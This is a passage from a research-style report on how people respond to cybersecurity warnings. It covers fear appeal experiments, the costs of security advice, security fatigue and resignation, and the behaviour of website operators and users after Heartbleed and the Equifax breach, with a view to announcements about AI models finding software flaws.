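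The threat message also led more people to abandon the experiment (66.2%, compared with 62.1% in the control group), a statistically significant difference. Of those who saw the combined message, 63.8% left, which was not reliably different from the control group. Leaving might be avoidance, which Witte would count as fear control, but people who have just read that a strange website could infect their computer also protect themselves by closing it.

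The researchers warn that the most cautious people may have left, which would make the threat message look less effective than it was. This could not explain the whole gap in logging out. For every 1,000 people who saw each message, about 41 more left the threat group than the control group. If all 41 would have logged out, the share of the threat group logging out would rise from 18% to about 27%, still well below the 36% who logged out after reading the advice.

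The other wordings had less effect. Telling people that they could win money by behaving safely, or lose it by behaving unsafely, increased purchases from the trusted vendor but did not reliably change the other three choices. The two messages worked about equally well. About 58% of those who saw each message dropped out of the experiment, reliably fewer than the 62.1% in the control group. *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior* (Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and colleagues, 2020) reports a later laboratory experiment in which a message about losses did lead to safer behaviour.

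### A spyware warning and its replication

Alarming announcements could make a threat seem so grave that people doubt any remedy would work. A widely discussed experiment in *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors* (Johnston and Warkentin, 2010) seemed to support this. It used a message from a university's computing office to staff and students. The message warned that 91% of home computers were infected with spyware (software that installs itself, sometimes without the owner's consent), that anti-virus programs could not stop it, and that it could lead to identity theft. It then recommended anti-spyware software, which it described as proven and easy to install, and gave directions to a free copy on the university's website.

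The message used three short paragraphs to cover how severe the threat was, how susceptible readers were to it, how well the software worked and whether readers could use it. The 215 people in the main group answered the same questions before and after reading it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating rose from 3.60 to 3.93 for the threat's severity, from 3.23 to 3.69 for their own susceptibility, from 3.72 to 4.08 for the software's effectiveness and from 3.54 to 3.75 for their ability to use it. A message can therefore raise both perceived threat and confidence in dealing with it, at least when the remedy is a free download.

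Compared with other readers, those who thought spyware was more severe had less faith in the software and much less confidence in their ability to use it. The path coefficients, which measure how closely two beliefs go together, were −0.29 and −0.44, where zero means no link. If believing spyware was severe caused the lower confidence, stressing how bad AI-enabled attacks could be would push people towards fatalism.

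Samtani, Zhu and Yu (2019), in *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors*, repeated the study with 276 online workers and got the opposite result. People who rated spyware as more severe had more faith in the software (0.32) and more confidence in themselves (0.24). Those who felt more likely to be infected had slightly less of both (−0.17 and −0.19), whereas the original study had found no reliable link. Neither study varied severity independently of the rest of the message, so these coefficients show which beliefs people hold together, not what would happen if a writer made the threat sound worse. Given this limitation and the conflicting results, the claim that severity erodes confidence has little support.

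In the replication, workers who had already answered the questions before the message gave different answers about efficacy from those who had not, which suggests that the first survey itself changed some people's views. Both studies measured only whether people intended to use anti-spyware software in the next three months, not whether they installed it.

In both studies, readers who believed that their institution and the people around them wanted them to use the software had stronger intentions to use it, with coefficients of 0.30 in the original and 0.31 in the replication. In the original, this link was stronger than the link between intentions and either kind of efficacy. Protection motivation theory does not include social influence. An employee who reads an AI company's warning may therefore respond mainly to whether their manager and colleagues take it seriously.

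### Passwords on the day and six weeks later

Mwagwabi, McGill and Dixon (2018), in *Short-term and Long-term Effects of Fear Appeals*, measured intentions and behaviour in the same people and later followed up with them. They randomly assigned 419 internet users in the United States to either password training or no training. The training session covered how common and damaging password attacks are, effective precautions, and how to build a password from the first letters of a memorable sentence. It included questions to check that participants were paying attention. Everyone then created a password for returning to the survey website.

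The effect of training on people's intention to follow password guidelines was more than three times as large as its effect on the strength of their passwords. On a scale from 1 to 7, trained people scored 6.22 for intention and untrained people scored 5.29, an effect size of about 0.83. Password strength averaged 41.8 bits with training and 37.9 without, where each additional bit doubles the number of possible passwords an attacker has to consider. This is an effect size of about 0.23, so measuring only intentions would have overstated the effect on behaviour.

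The gain of 3.9 bits was still useful because it multiplies the number of possible passwords by about 15, although the formula assumes that people choose characters at random, which they don't. People may also have put little effort into a password that protected only a survey, so the result could understate how much training would strengthen a bank password.

Six weeks later the difference in intentions had almost disappeared. Trained people scored 5.42 and untrained people 5.33, a difference easily explained by chance. Only 194 people gave usable answers to this follow-up, so it could have missed a small lasting benefit, but it would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as the original one. The training did not backfire either, since the trained group scored no lower than the untrained group. Mwagwabi and colleagues did not test whether people were still choosing stronger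 passwords.

Repeating a warning might help. Mwagwabi and colleagues describe an experiment by Boss and colleagues (2015) in which people received messages about backing up their hard drives three times over several months. The results suggested that fear appeals could still affect behaviour months after the first one. But the researchers were still sending messages while they measured behaviour, so the later messages may have produced the later results. The messages left out efficacy, so this is one of the few security experiments that resemble a warning without reassurance. The messages still warned of a specific loss that a specific, familiar action would prevent.

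The timing of a warning within a session also matters. In *Enhancing password security through interactive fear appeals*, Vance and colleagues (2013) recorded the passwords that 354 people from 65 countries chose when they registered on a working website. Neither a fixed fear message nor a password-strength meter reliably made the passwords stronger, but a fear message that responded to what the person was typing did. A later paper, *Do Security Fear Appeals Work When They Interrupt Tasks* (2022), explains that people registering on a website want to finish, so they give little attention to a warning that interrupts them unless it reacts to what they do.

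Security messages can have a large effect when they appear as people make a choice. In an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, some people were shown a warning against reusing passwords as they typed. Of those who received it, 88% created a unique password, compared with 4% of those who did not. *Fear might motivate secure password choices in the short term*, by Dupuis, Renaud and Jennings, points out that few protective actions allow such immediate feedback, and that back-ups, for example, do not.

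Fixed messages can be useful, since the advice in the European shop was also a fixed pop-up. But those shoppers had money at stake, and the advice named choices they were about to make. A newspaper report about an AI model is fixed, interrupts what the reader is doing, and reaches most people when they aren't looking at their security settings.

Specific warnings also seem to work better than vague ones. Schuetz, Lowry and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Abstract Versus Concrete Fear Appeals in Information Security*, found across three experiments that concrete descriptions of a threat affected both intentions and behaviour more than abstract ones did. Anthropic's announcement gave software makers concrete examples, such as the flaw in OpenBSD, but left the danger to households abstract.

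### Which beliefs predict protective action

Most security research on these theories uses surveys to look for links between people's beliefs and their intentions. *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management* (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2023) pooled 383 studies from 341 articles to test six versions of the theories. Efficacy predicted people's motivation to protect themselves more strongly than perceived threat did. Feeling afraid also mattered more than judging a threat to be serious or likely.

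In Mwagwabi and colleagues' data, confidence in creating strong passwords had the strongest link with intentions (coefficients of 0.47 in the untrained group and 0.60 in the trained group). Belief that strong passwords work had a much weaker link (0.19 and 0.18), similar to that of fear (0.18 and 0.13). Perceived severity and susceptibility had no direct link with intentions. People who felt more susceptible were more afraid, and more frightened people had slightly stronger intentions, but multiplying the two links gives an indirect effect of only about 0.04.

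This ranking puts self-efficacy first, although Bigsby and Albarracín found that statements about people's capability did not make a fear message more effective. Self-efficacy may matter more than belief in the remedy but be harder for a message to change. The password training raised belief in the remedy by about one standard deviation but self-efficacy by only about a quarter of one, even though it included a practice exercise.

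The order of cause and effect is uncertain too. Someone who has used a password manager for years will feel capable of using one, so the behaviour may have produced the confidence. Researchers have often studied what correlates with self-efficacy in security but have seldom tried to raise it. A review cited in *MORPHEUS* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2025) identified 276 variables as possible causes or outcomes of self-efficacy, but only 13 designs for interventions.

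Lowry and colleagues found that the burden of acting, as researchers currently measure it, did not predict motivation, and Mwagwabi and colleagues found the same for the difficulty of remembering strong passwords. Both suspect the questions used to measure these factors more than they suspect protection motivation theory. Mwagwabi and colleagues, for example, had asked only about memory and not about the time it takes to make up a password. The rewards of carrying on as before, which most studies leave out, had a strong effect in the pooled data, reducing people's motivation to protect themselves and increasing their motivation to respond defensively.

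Lowry and colleagues conclude that researchers should model danger control and fear control as separate processes. Their conclusion supports the central distinction in Witte's theory, but not the claim that people switch suddenly from one process to the other at a critical point.

Fear may also matter more when people's own property is at risk. Mwagwabi and colleagues note that fear predicted people's intentions to protect their own accounts and files, but not employees' intentions to protect their employer's data, unless the employees felt committed to the organisation. Believing that an attack was likely predicted intentions to take more care in several workplace studies, but in almost no studies of personal devices. Telling a hospital's staff how likely an attack is may therefore protect the hospital better than frightening them.

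### The case against using fear

Some security researchers think that organisations should stop frightening people altogether. *Cyber Security Fear Appeals* (Renaud and Dupuis, 2019) presents practical and ethical arguments against using fear. One practical argument is that many precautions have to become habits, and a habit needs a cue and a reward. If fear is the cue, somebody has to frighten people again each time, and their only reward is relief. People may also take the recommended action while they are afraid, then stop once the fear wears off.

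Renaud and Dupuis support their concern with two programmes for teenagers that initially looked promising. Scared Straight took adolescents with behavioural problems to meet prison inmates, and later studies found harmful effects. Another programme gave teenagers a doll that needed constant care, to discourage early pregnancy. Early evaluations were positive, but a 2016 evaluation found that participants were more likely to become pregnant.

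These cases are a good argument for following up with people over time. They are weaker evidence about security messages, because those are much shorter and ask for much smaller changes. The doll programme also may not have worked through fear. The argument about habits is stronger, but it doesn't apply to steps people take only once, such as switching on automatic updates.

The ethical objections to fear appeals would hold even if the appeals worked. Fear appeals may cause distress and interfere with people's freedom to decide for themselves, and the distress accumulates when campaigners in every field use them. They can encourage organisations to blame people for insecure behaviour when the organisations' own demands are unreasonable. They can also make people they do not mention complacent. For example, an AI company that talks only about banks and power grids could give householders the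 impression that their own devices are safe.

Renaud and Dupuis discuss a utilitarian approach, which adds up the benefits and harms to everyone, including people who never see the message. They argue that nobody can yet calculate this because the evidence on the benefits conflicts and long-term studies are few. For a later paper, *Scoping the ethical principles of cybersecurity fear appeals* (2020), Dupuis and Renaud asked people who send such messages and people who receive them which ethical concerns matter.

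Dupuis and Renaud then ran a trial with Jennings that tested part of their own argument. They randomly assigned 799 online workers to watch one of four videos. One showed scenery with music, another described data breaches and how vulnerable people's passwords are, a third explained what to do about passwords, and the last combined the threat with the advice. Participants could not skip ahead before the video ended. Fear raised intentions to use better passwords, but both groups that saw the threat also reported more negative feelings afterwards than the groups that did not.

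Dupuis and colleagues write in one place that fear led to stronger passwords, but they measured intentions, which changed far more than passwords did in Mwagwabi and colleagues' experiment. They also measured feelings immediately after the video, so their warning that fear could backfire in the long term is a prediction. *Scaring People is Not Enough*, by Dupuis, Jennings and Renaud, appears to report the same experiment. It concludes that a security message should not use fear without also giving information about what to do and whether it works. This is more moderate than the headline of UW Bothell's 2022 notice about their research, *Why companies should stop scaring employees about cybersecurity*.

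The trials support critics of using fear more on its side effects than on harm to behaviour. Threats caused distress in one experiment and led some people to drop out of another, but no experiment here found that a threat made people behave less securely. Mwagwabi and colleagues' study was the only one to follow up several weeks after a single message, and by then the effect had faded but not reversed.

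The best argument against using fear may be that it is often unnecessary. In the European shop, the advice worked as well alone as with the threat. IT Brew's *A helpful security motivator* (2023) reports a Washington State University study in which both fear and a sense of responsibility motivated people to protect computer systems, and fear did only slightly better. A company that gave up frightening language might therefore lose little. However, the shoppers had to look at the advice. Outside an experiment, people might not read the advice without a threat, and none of these trials tested that.

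### From a warning on the screen to a story in the news

These experiments assigned messages at random, so differences in what people did can usually be attributed to the message. The experiments are good evidence for choosing between two versions of a page telling customers how to secure their accounts, but an AI company's announcement differs from such a page in how much attention it gets, what remedy it offers and how long people must wait before they can act.

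As in the health experiments, participants were almost certain to notice the message. They closed a pop-up, watched a video or answered questions about what they had read, and Samtani and colleagues required them to spend at least a minute reading before the next question. Newspaper readers can stop at the headline, so the same wording is likely to affect them less.

The remedies were also complete and available. A strong password protects the account it belongs to, and the university's anti-spyware software was free to download. The threat message in the European shop came closest to an announcement without advice, since it described a danger and told people only to navigate safely. Even there, the safe choices were on the screen, so we cannot learn from these experiments whether householders with no step to take would respond with a little extra care, with indifference or with fatalism.

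The delay before people can act may be the greatest obstacle. In the experiments, people could act within minutes of reading the message. Anthropic announced thousands of flaws while many still had no patch, so many readers would have to wait weeks or months to take the most useful step, installing the patch. If motivation fades as fast as it did after the password training, much of it will be gone by then. A company that wants people to install the patch would then need to contact them again when it is ready.

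## Why people do or do not follow security advice

The shoppers and password trainees in those experiments were shown the advice directly. In everyday life, people come across far more security advice than they follow. Their reasons for not following it mostly concern effort, personal risk and trust, so an announcement could frighten them without changing any of these.

### The daily cost of advice

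Security experts often call people lazy for choosing weak passwords or clicking past warnings. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, disagreed. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring most security advice is rational because following it costs people more than the attacks do. By his test, advice is worth following only if

*cost of following it < reduction in the chance of an attack × harm from an attack*

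Everyone who follows security advice spends time and effort on it, usually every day, while only the few who become victims suffer the harm. Suppose 1% of users fall victim to an attack each year and each loses 10 hours recovering. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack. *Should people follow the security advice we give them?*, in Communications of the ACM, concluded that almost all security for ordinary users must require nearly no effort.

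Herley applied the test to phishing, in which criminals use fake emails and websites to steal passwords. The standard advice was to read web addresses carefully, and he assumed that this would take a minute a day:

- The United States had about 180 million adults online. He valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage, so one hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion.
- A minute a day adds up to about six hours a year, which makes the advice cost $15.9 billion.
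- Phishing stole about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user.

The advice cost about 265 times as much as the thefts. Herley separately estimated that victims spent $96 million worth of time cleaning up, but the advice still cost about 100 times as much as the thefts and cleanup combined. Individual users had even less to gain, since US banks refunded most stolen money and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days.

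These figures are from 2009, and the minute a day is an assumption. Losses may well be much higher now, but they would have to be about 100 times higher to reverse the result. A more serious limitation is that Herley measured losses in a population where many people already took precautions. His figures can show that an extra piece of advice is not worth adding, but not that people could safely drop their existing precautions.

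The result also depends on the advice being a daily chore. Suppose switching on automatic updates takes ten minutes and lasts for the four years someone keeps a phone, which averages 2.5 minutes a year. If it halves the 1% risk in the earlier example, it saves three minutes a year and is just worth doing. If AI tools tripled the risk to 3%, it would save nine minutes. A minute of daily vigilance takes 365 minutes a year, so even if it worked perfectly, it would be worthwhile only if at least 61% of people would otherwise become victims each year. News of more capable attackers therefore makes one-time steps clearly worthwhile but barely strengthens the case for advice to "stay vigilant".

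### Costs that fall on other people

Ignoring security advice can be rational for a householder and still be bad for everyone else. Criminals assemble hijacked home computers into botnets, networks that they use to attack other people, and the owners may never notice. Suppose an unpatched computer has a 2% chance of joining a botnet each year, and that its owner would lose one hour as a result and strangers would lose 20 hours. The expected loss is 1.2 minutes a year for the owner and 24 minutes for the strangers. A precaution that takes five minutes a year is then not worth the owner's time, but it is easily worthwhile when everyone's time is counted.

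When Herley assessed security advice, he compared its cost only with the losses of users and their banks. That is reasonable for phishing, where the target is the victim's own account, but less so for software updates, because an unpatched computer can be used against others. Herley did know that attacks harm other people, and described a spam campaign of 350 million messages that made $2,731 in sales. If 1% reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, recipients lost time worth more than $28,000.

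This objection weakens the claim that ignoring security advice is harmless, but it also helps explain why people ignore the advice. Even with a stronger warning, strangers would still lose the 24 minutes, not the owner. Appealing to people's sense of responsibility might help. Software that updates itself would also help, because it takes almost no effort from the owner.

### Too much advice, in no order

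Even people who want to follow security advice have trouble choosing which to follow. *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles, Warford and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,264 online documents. Of these, 229 were advertisements and another 421, including many news reports, contained nothing a reader could act on. The remaining 614 gave ordinary users 374 different pieces of advice, including 205 from the US government.

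Researchers asked 1,586 users, chosen to resemble the US population, how easy a set of security recommendations would be to follow, and asked 41 security professionals whether the recommendations would work. The professionals considered 89% of them effective, and the users gave only 49 the worst possible rating on any measure of practicality. But the professionals placed 118 different recommendations among the top five things people should do, and the users placed 146 among their top three.

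The figure of 118 probably exaggerates the disagreement. Each professional rated only about 38 of the 374 items on average, and might have been more selective after reading them all. The professionals agreed more about the most important steps. Updating systems and using a different password for each account were among their highest priorities, as in earlier surveys of experts, while two-step login ranked 25th.

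People can give only limited time and effort to security, a limit that researchers call a compliance budget. *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection* describes this budget as one reason people reject advice. Once people reach their limit, they can take on a new precaution only by dropping an old one. An AI company that published its own list of twenty tips could therefore leave readers less safe if the new tips displaced better ones. Herley similarly argued that exaggerating one danger takes attention from another, and that exaggerating all of them teaches people to ignore the warnings.

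### Who people think gets hacked

People also decide which advice applies to them by imagining who the attackers are and what they want. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, interviewed 33 home computer users and identified eight mental models, four of viruses and four of hackers. Some people pictured hackers as burglars who might break into any computer. Others thought hackers pursued "big fish", meaning rich or important people, or worked for criminals who wanted large companies' databases. Someone who believes hackers want only big fish has a sensible reason to skip precautions at home. Wash found that people used these models to justify ignoring expert advice, and he argued that this helps botnets, which rely on ordinary computers.

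People with only a vague idea of a threat may protect themselves less than people with a mistaken one. *Too Much Knowledge?* (Wash and Rader, 2015), a large representative survey of US internet users, found that people with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to report protecting themselves. However, better-educated people tended to take fewer precautions even though their beliefs were more sophisticated. The survey cannot show whether firmer beliefs would have led people to protect themselves.

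News may do little to make these beliefs more precise. Rader and Wash (2015), in *Identifying Patterns in Informal Sources of Security Information*, used software to sort the topics in three kinds of material. Stories from friends and family mostly concerned who carries out attacks, expert material explained how attacks work, and news focused on the consequences. A regular newspaper reader could therefore know what thieves stole from a hospital without knowing which precaution would have stopped them.

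AI could make the "big-fish" model, the belief that hackers only go after rich or important people, more mistaken than it was in 2010. If software can attack thousands of targets with little effort, criminals have less need to pick out the rich ones. Telling householders who hold this belief that they could be targets too is more useful than telling them how powerful the software is.

### The reasons people give

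In April 2016, Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek surveyed 526 adults who closely matched the US census (*How I Learned to be Secure*, 2016). People most often rejected security advice because it was inconvenient, and almost as often because it contained too much marketing or because nothing bad had happened to them yet.

People who accepted advice mostly did so because it made sense to them or because they trusted the source. Fewer said that the information had made them more afraid of something bad happening. For updates, antivirus software and two-step login, people relied more on trust in the source than on their own judgement of the advice. Both results are a problem for an AI company, which warns of a danger while selling the technology behind it. Readers may see the warning as advertising, and they are least able to judge advice about these protections, which matter most here.

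Some people who did not follow security advice had never received it. Among the 28% who never used two-step login, 64% had never seen information about it or a prompt to switch it on. Only 29% of all respondents thought updates were mainly for security, while 40% thought they were mainly for fixing bugs and preventing crashes, and 30% for adding features. People in the last two groups could read that AI had found flaws in every major operating system and not realise that updating was the remedy.

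Fagan and Khan (2016), in *Why Do They Do What They Do?*, compared people who followed common security advice with people who did not. They asked 290 workers on an online job marketplace about installing updates, using a password manager, using two-step login and changing passwords. Fagan's 2017 dissertation, *Emotionally and Socially Aware Approaches to Understanding and Changing Users’ Cybersecurity Behavior*, includes this study and reports that people who ignored the advice generally saw less risk in ignoring it than followers did. Fagan also found that update messages often annoyed or confused people, and suggests that such feelings bring back memories of earlier bad experiences.

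On this evidence, people who follow security advice and people who don't may both be weighing its burden against its benefits, but with different estimates of the risk. Those estimates, like self-efficacy, could also result from the behaviour. Someone who has postponed updates for years without trouble has some evidence that postponing is safe, and also a motive to believe it. If a low estimate of the risk is an excuse for ignoring the advice, correcting it will change behaviour less than Herley's argument implies.

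People also report more diligence in surveys than they show in practice. In the 2016 survey, 78% said that they installed updates immediately or soon after hearing of them. Redmiles and her co-authors contrast this with an analysis of records from the security company Symantec, which found that users had fixed at most 14% of flaws by the time attackers had a way to exploit them. The first figure measures people and the second measures machines, but the gap is still large.

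### Fatigue and resignation

Security fatigue is weariness with having to think about security. Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues described it in *Security Fatigue* (2016), after interviewing 40 computer users about online security. They had not set out to study fatigue, but more than half of the interviewees mentioned it. Some asked why anyone would target them, and others thought security was their bank's job. Some wondered how they could protect their data when large organisations kept failing to protect theirs.

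Those remarks sound alike but express different beliefs. People who ask "why me?" are judging their risk, and leaving security to the bank can be sensible when the bank refunds losses. Only the last remark comes close to fatalism, since it implies that precautions would fail. Tired people may want fewer decisions, so a device that updates overnight would suit them, whereas a fatalist would expect the update to achieve nothing.

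Research on privacy has a related idea, digital resignation. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation*, used the term for people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They considered this a reasonable response to people's circumstances and argued that companies encourage it, for instance by making privacy policies hard to understand. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015), an earlier survey of 1,506 Americans, classed 58% as resigned because they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little.

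The two-part test is useful because it separates resigned people from those who don't care. But we can't assume the 58% figure also holds for hacking, because a householder can block many attacks with an update, while a shopper has few ways to stop a retailer from recording purchases. If AI announcements persuade people that they have as little control over security as over marketing, they will have less reason to be resigned about hacking but will feel resigned anyway.

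Herley described a report that an unpatched Windows computer would be compromised within 12 minutes of going online. He suggested that a user who heard this might wonder whether even basic precautions were worth taking. But the claim concerned unpatched computers, so it was a reason to install patches.

### Prompts and other people

Much protective behaviour begins with a prompt or a requirement rather than a decision about risk. In the 2016 survey, 80% of people said that a prompt from a device or program, such as an update reminder, had led them to adopt at least one precaution. Some 53% named a precaution that was compulsory or automatic. Only 28% had learned one from a bad experience or from hearing about somebody else's.

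Friends can also influence how people respond to security advice. Das, Kramer and colleagues tested this on 50,000 Facebook users in *Increasing Security Sensitivity with Social Proof* (2014). Some people saw a notice promoting Facebook's security features, and others saw a version that also mentioned their friends' use of such features. The most effective version, which gave the number of friends who used them, led 37% more people to look at the features than the plain notice did. This is stronger evidence about attention than about protection, because looking at a feature is easier than using it.

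Fagan and Khan, by contrast, found that people's individual reasons outweighed social ones. The two results are compatible if people respond to what their friends do without noticing it, or without mentioning it when asked. In that case, surveys will underestimate social influence, and the Facebook experiment is better evidence because it recorded what people clicked.

### Telling fatalism from reasonable inaction

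Someone who ignores an announcement about a dangerous AI capability may think that they are an unlikely target, that the precaution is too much trouble, or that it would not work. Only the last belief is fatalism. Researchers can distinguish these reasons in a survey by asking people to estimate their risk with and without the precaution. The answers below are invented examples for three people who have not switched on two-step login.

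| Question | Feels safe | Finds it too much trouble | Fatalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100 people like you without two-step login, how many will lose an account to hackers this year? | 2 | 20 | 90 |
| Of 100 people like you with two-step login, how many will? | 1 | 12 | 89 |
| If switching it on took no time or effort, would you do it? | Perhaps | Yes | No, it wouldn't help |

The difference between the first two answers is the benefit the person expects from two-step login. People who feel safe and fatalists both expect very little, so asking only whether it would help them much would not distinguish the two groups. The estimates themselves do, because people who feel safe give low ones and fatalists give high ones. The third question identifies people who believe two-step login works but object to the effort.

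Before and after an announcement, researchers could ask the same people to estimate how often attacks succeed against people who ignore security advice and against people who follow it. If the announcement encourages protection, the first estimate should rise and the second should stay low. If it causes fatalism, both should rise and the gap between them should close. Many people are bad at estimating frequencies, so the direction of change matters more than the exact numbers.

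Redmiles, Warford and colleagues used four questions that would add detail about effort. They asked people how confident they were that they could follow a piece of advice, and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult following it would be. All four answers correlated with whether people reported following the advice. But only security professionals judged whether the advice worked, so researchers could not use these questions alone to identify a fatalist who finds two-step login easy but thinks it doesn't work.

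Researchers should also ask survey respondents who would pay if something went wrong. A customer who expects a refund from the bank has a reason to do nothing that is unrelated to hopelessness. Customers may still misjudge the risk of attack, so researchers should compare their estimates with actual attack rates before calling the inaction reasonable.

### "AI can now break any software"

All the behavioural studies above predate the 2026 announcements. *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity* (Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of assessing people's weaknesses published between 2017 and 2025, and its classification includes AI mainly as a tool that people trust too much and check too little. Another recent review, by Desolda and colleagues, connects 50 human factors to six familiar threats, such as phishing and poorly managed passwords. Neither review was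 designed to test whether people respond differently to a warning about AI than to one about human hackers, so any prediction about AI warnings has to extrapolate from findings about older threats.

A householder and a ten-person accountancy firm with no security staff might both read the headline "AI can now break any software", but the firm has more to lose because it holds clients' tax records. If each employee spent a minute a day on vigilance, the firm would lose about 42 hours over 250 working days. If an attack would take up 400 hours of work, that vigilance saves time overall only if it cuts the yearly chance of an attack by more than ten percentage points. Spending four hours setting up automatic updates and two-step login needs to cut the chance by only one point to make up the time within a year.

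| Explanation | Householder | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of advice | Ignores calls for vigilance but may take a step that needs only minutes | Spends a few hours on set-up but resists daily checks |
| Too much advice | Cannot tell which of many steps matters, and picks one or none | Postpones a decision, or does whatever its IT supplier puts first |
| Mental models | Does nothing if hackers want big fish; takes care if they are burglars | Considers itself too small to attack, despite its client records |
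| Experience and trust | Dismisses the headline as marketing, especially if never hacked | Waits for a software supplier or professional body to confirm it |
| Security fatigue | Skips the article | Staff keep postponing update reminders |
| Digital resignation | Worries but gives up, since "any software" includes updated software | Concludes that only its software suppliers can solve the problem |
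| Prompts and other people | Acts when a phone or a relative suggests it | Acts when a client, insurer or supplier requires it |

Most of these explanations predict that people will do nothing even though they don't despair. Resignation is the exception, and the word "any" in the headline makes it more likely because it seems to rule out every remedy. Readers who drew that conclusion would be misled, because fixing a program's known flaws is still useful when others remain undiscovered.

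The explanations also imply different remedies. If effort is the main obstacle, people will act once the step takes a minute, regardless of the headlines. If the obstacle is mistaken ideas about hackers, few people will take even an easy step until someone explains why criminals would target them. The 2016 survey gives some reason to start by making the steps easier, since many more people credited prompts and automatic settings for their precautions than credited bad experiences, their own or other people's.

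## What people did after earlier security alarms

Surveys like these depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Website scans, password logs and credit files record behaviour directly, and researchers have used all three to study what happened after major security alarms. Most professionals who ran websites quickly took the most urgent step, but far fewer completed the remaining ones, and ordinary users did even less.

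### How websites responded to Heartbleed

On April 7, 2014, the OpenSSL project disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in its free software, which websites use to encrypt their connections. An attacker could send a server a malformed request and get back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might contain passwords or the site's secret encryption key. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular had the flaw.

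OpenSSL released a patch the same day. All but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe within 22 hours, and all 100 within 48. By then 11.5% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, so between half and four-fifths of the affected sites had already been fixed. Patching slowed sharply after about two weeks, and 3.1% remained vulnerable in early June.

A patch did not help if an attacker had already copied the site's secret key. To be safe, the operator also had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate (the digital document proving a site's identity to browsers) and revoke the old one. Of the popular sites still vulnerable after two days, 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that did, one in seven kept the old key, which made the replacement useless, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. These were the slower sites,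 and more careful operators may have taken all these steps before the scans began. But Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues also found, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, that operators had not replaced the vast majority of vulnerable certificates.

Operators may have skipped this step because they could not tell whether anyone had stolen their key. By contrast, a 2008 flaw in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had made keys so predictable that attackers could list them all, so every affected operator knew that their key was worthless. Durumeric and colleagues found that operators patched Heartbleed faster than they had fixed the Debian flaw, but replaced certificates more slowly.

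### What a direct message added

On April 24, 17 days after the disclosure, the same researchers scanned the whole internet and found 588,686 vulnerable machines. More than half were devices such as printers and security cameras, whose owners probably had no way to patch them. The researchers looked up the network operators responsible for most of the rest, which gave them 4,648 contacts. They split these contacts at random into two groups, then emailed one group on April 28 and the other on May 7. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines, explained the flaw and linked to a recovery guide.

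After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the group still waiting for its email. The email therefore led about one extra contact in eight to start patching. This is an effect size (d) of about 0.32, using the same conversion as for fear messages earlier. That is close to the average for fear messages, but here the outcome was recorded behaviour, and the recipients had already had three weeks of worldwide publicity about the problem. The second group caught up once it received the email too, so the experiment cannot show how large the difference would have become.

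The email probably helped by listing vulnerable machines, not by alarming people. All seventeen recipients who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed and had done something about it. When explaining why some machines were still vulnerable, they most often said that they did not control them or that their own scans had missed them. This evidence is thin because the survey covered only people who had replied positively to the email.

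### What ordinary users did

Pew Research Center's *Main Findings* (2014) reports a telephone survey of 1,501 American adults about two and a half weeks after the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed. Among internet users, 64% had heard of Heartbleed and 39% said they had changed a password or closed an account because of it, which is 61% of those who had heard. Only 45% of those who had heard thought the flaw had put their information at risk, so at least 16% of them acted without believing they had been exposed. They may have thought changing a password was an easy precaution, or a website may have prompted them to do it.

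Security experts advised people to check that a site had installed the patch before changing their password, since a new password on an unpatched site was as exposed as the old one. The 39% includes anyone who changed theirs too soon.

Records of passwords show a much weaker response. *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used data from 249 people who had let researchers install monitoring software on their home computers. The software stored an encoded form of every password they typed into a website in 2017 and 2018. Sixty-three of them had accounts at sites that announced a breach in that period, mostly at Yahoo. Two changed their password on the breached site within a month, eight (13%) within three months and 21 (33%) at some point before the records ended.

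Even the 33% may be too high as a measure of response. The participants made 3,041 password changes of all kinds over the two years, so some of the 21 would probably have changed theirs anyway. Twelve of the 21 chose a password no stronger than the old one. The 21 also had an average of 30 similar passwords on other sites, which an attacker could try next. Fourteen of them changed some of these similar passwords within a month, but only about four each.

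The studies counted different things, which could explain much of the gap between Pew's 61% and these figures. Pew included a change to any account, while Bhagavatula and colleagues looked for a change at one particular site. Most of their participants were students, and the researchers did not know whether the companies had contacted them. Still, people who tell an interviewer they changed a password may not have changed the one that was at risk.

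### Equifax and the credit freeze

In September 2017 Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, announced that hackers had taken names, birth dates and Social Security numbers belonging to about 147 million people. Security experts and state attorneys general recommended a credit freeze, which blocks access to a person's credit file so that thieves can't open accounts in their name. In *Does Experience Matter?*, Blascak and Toh (2026) examined the anonymised Equifax files of about 12 million people. The share with a freeze in force rose from 0.7% before the announcement to 2.8% afterwards, so about 97% still had none. Google searches for "credit freeze" jumped in the week after the announcement and began to fall a week later.

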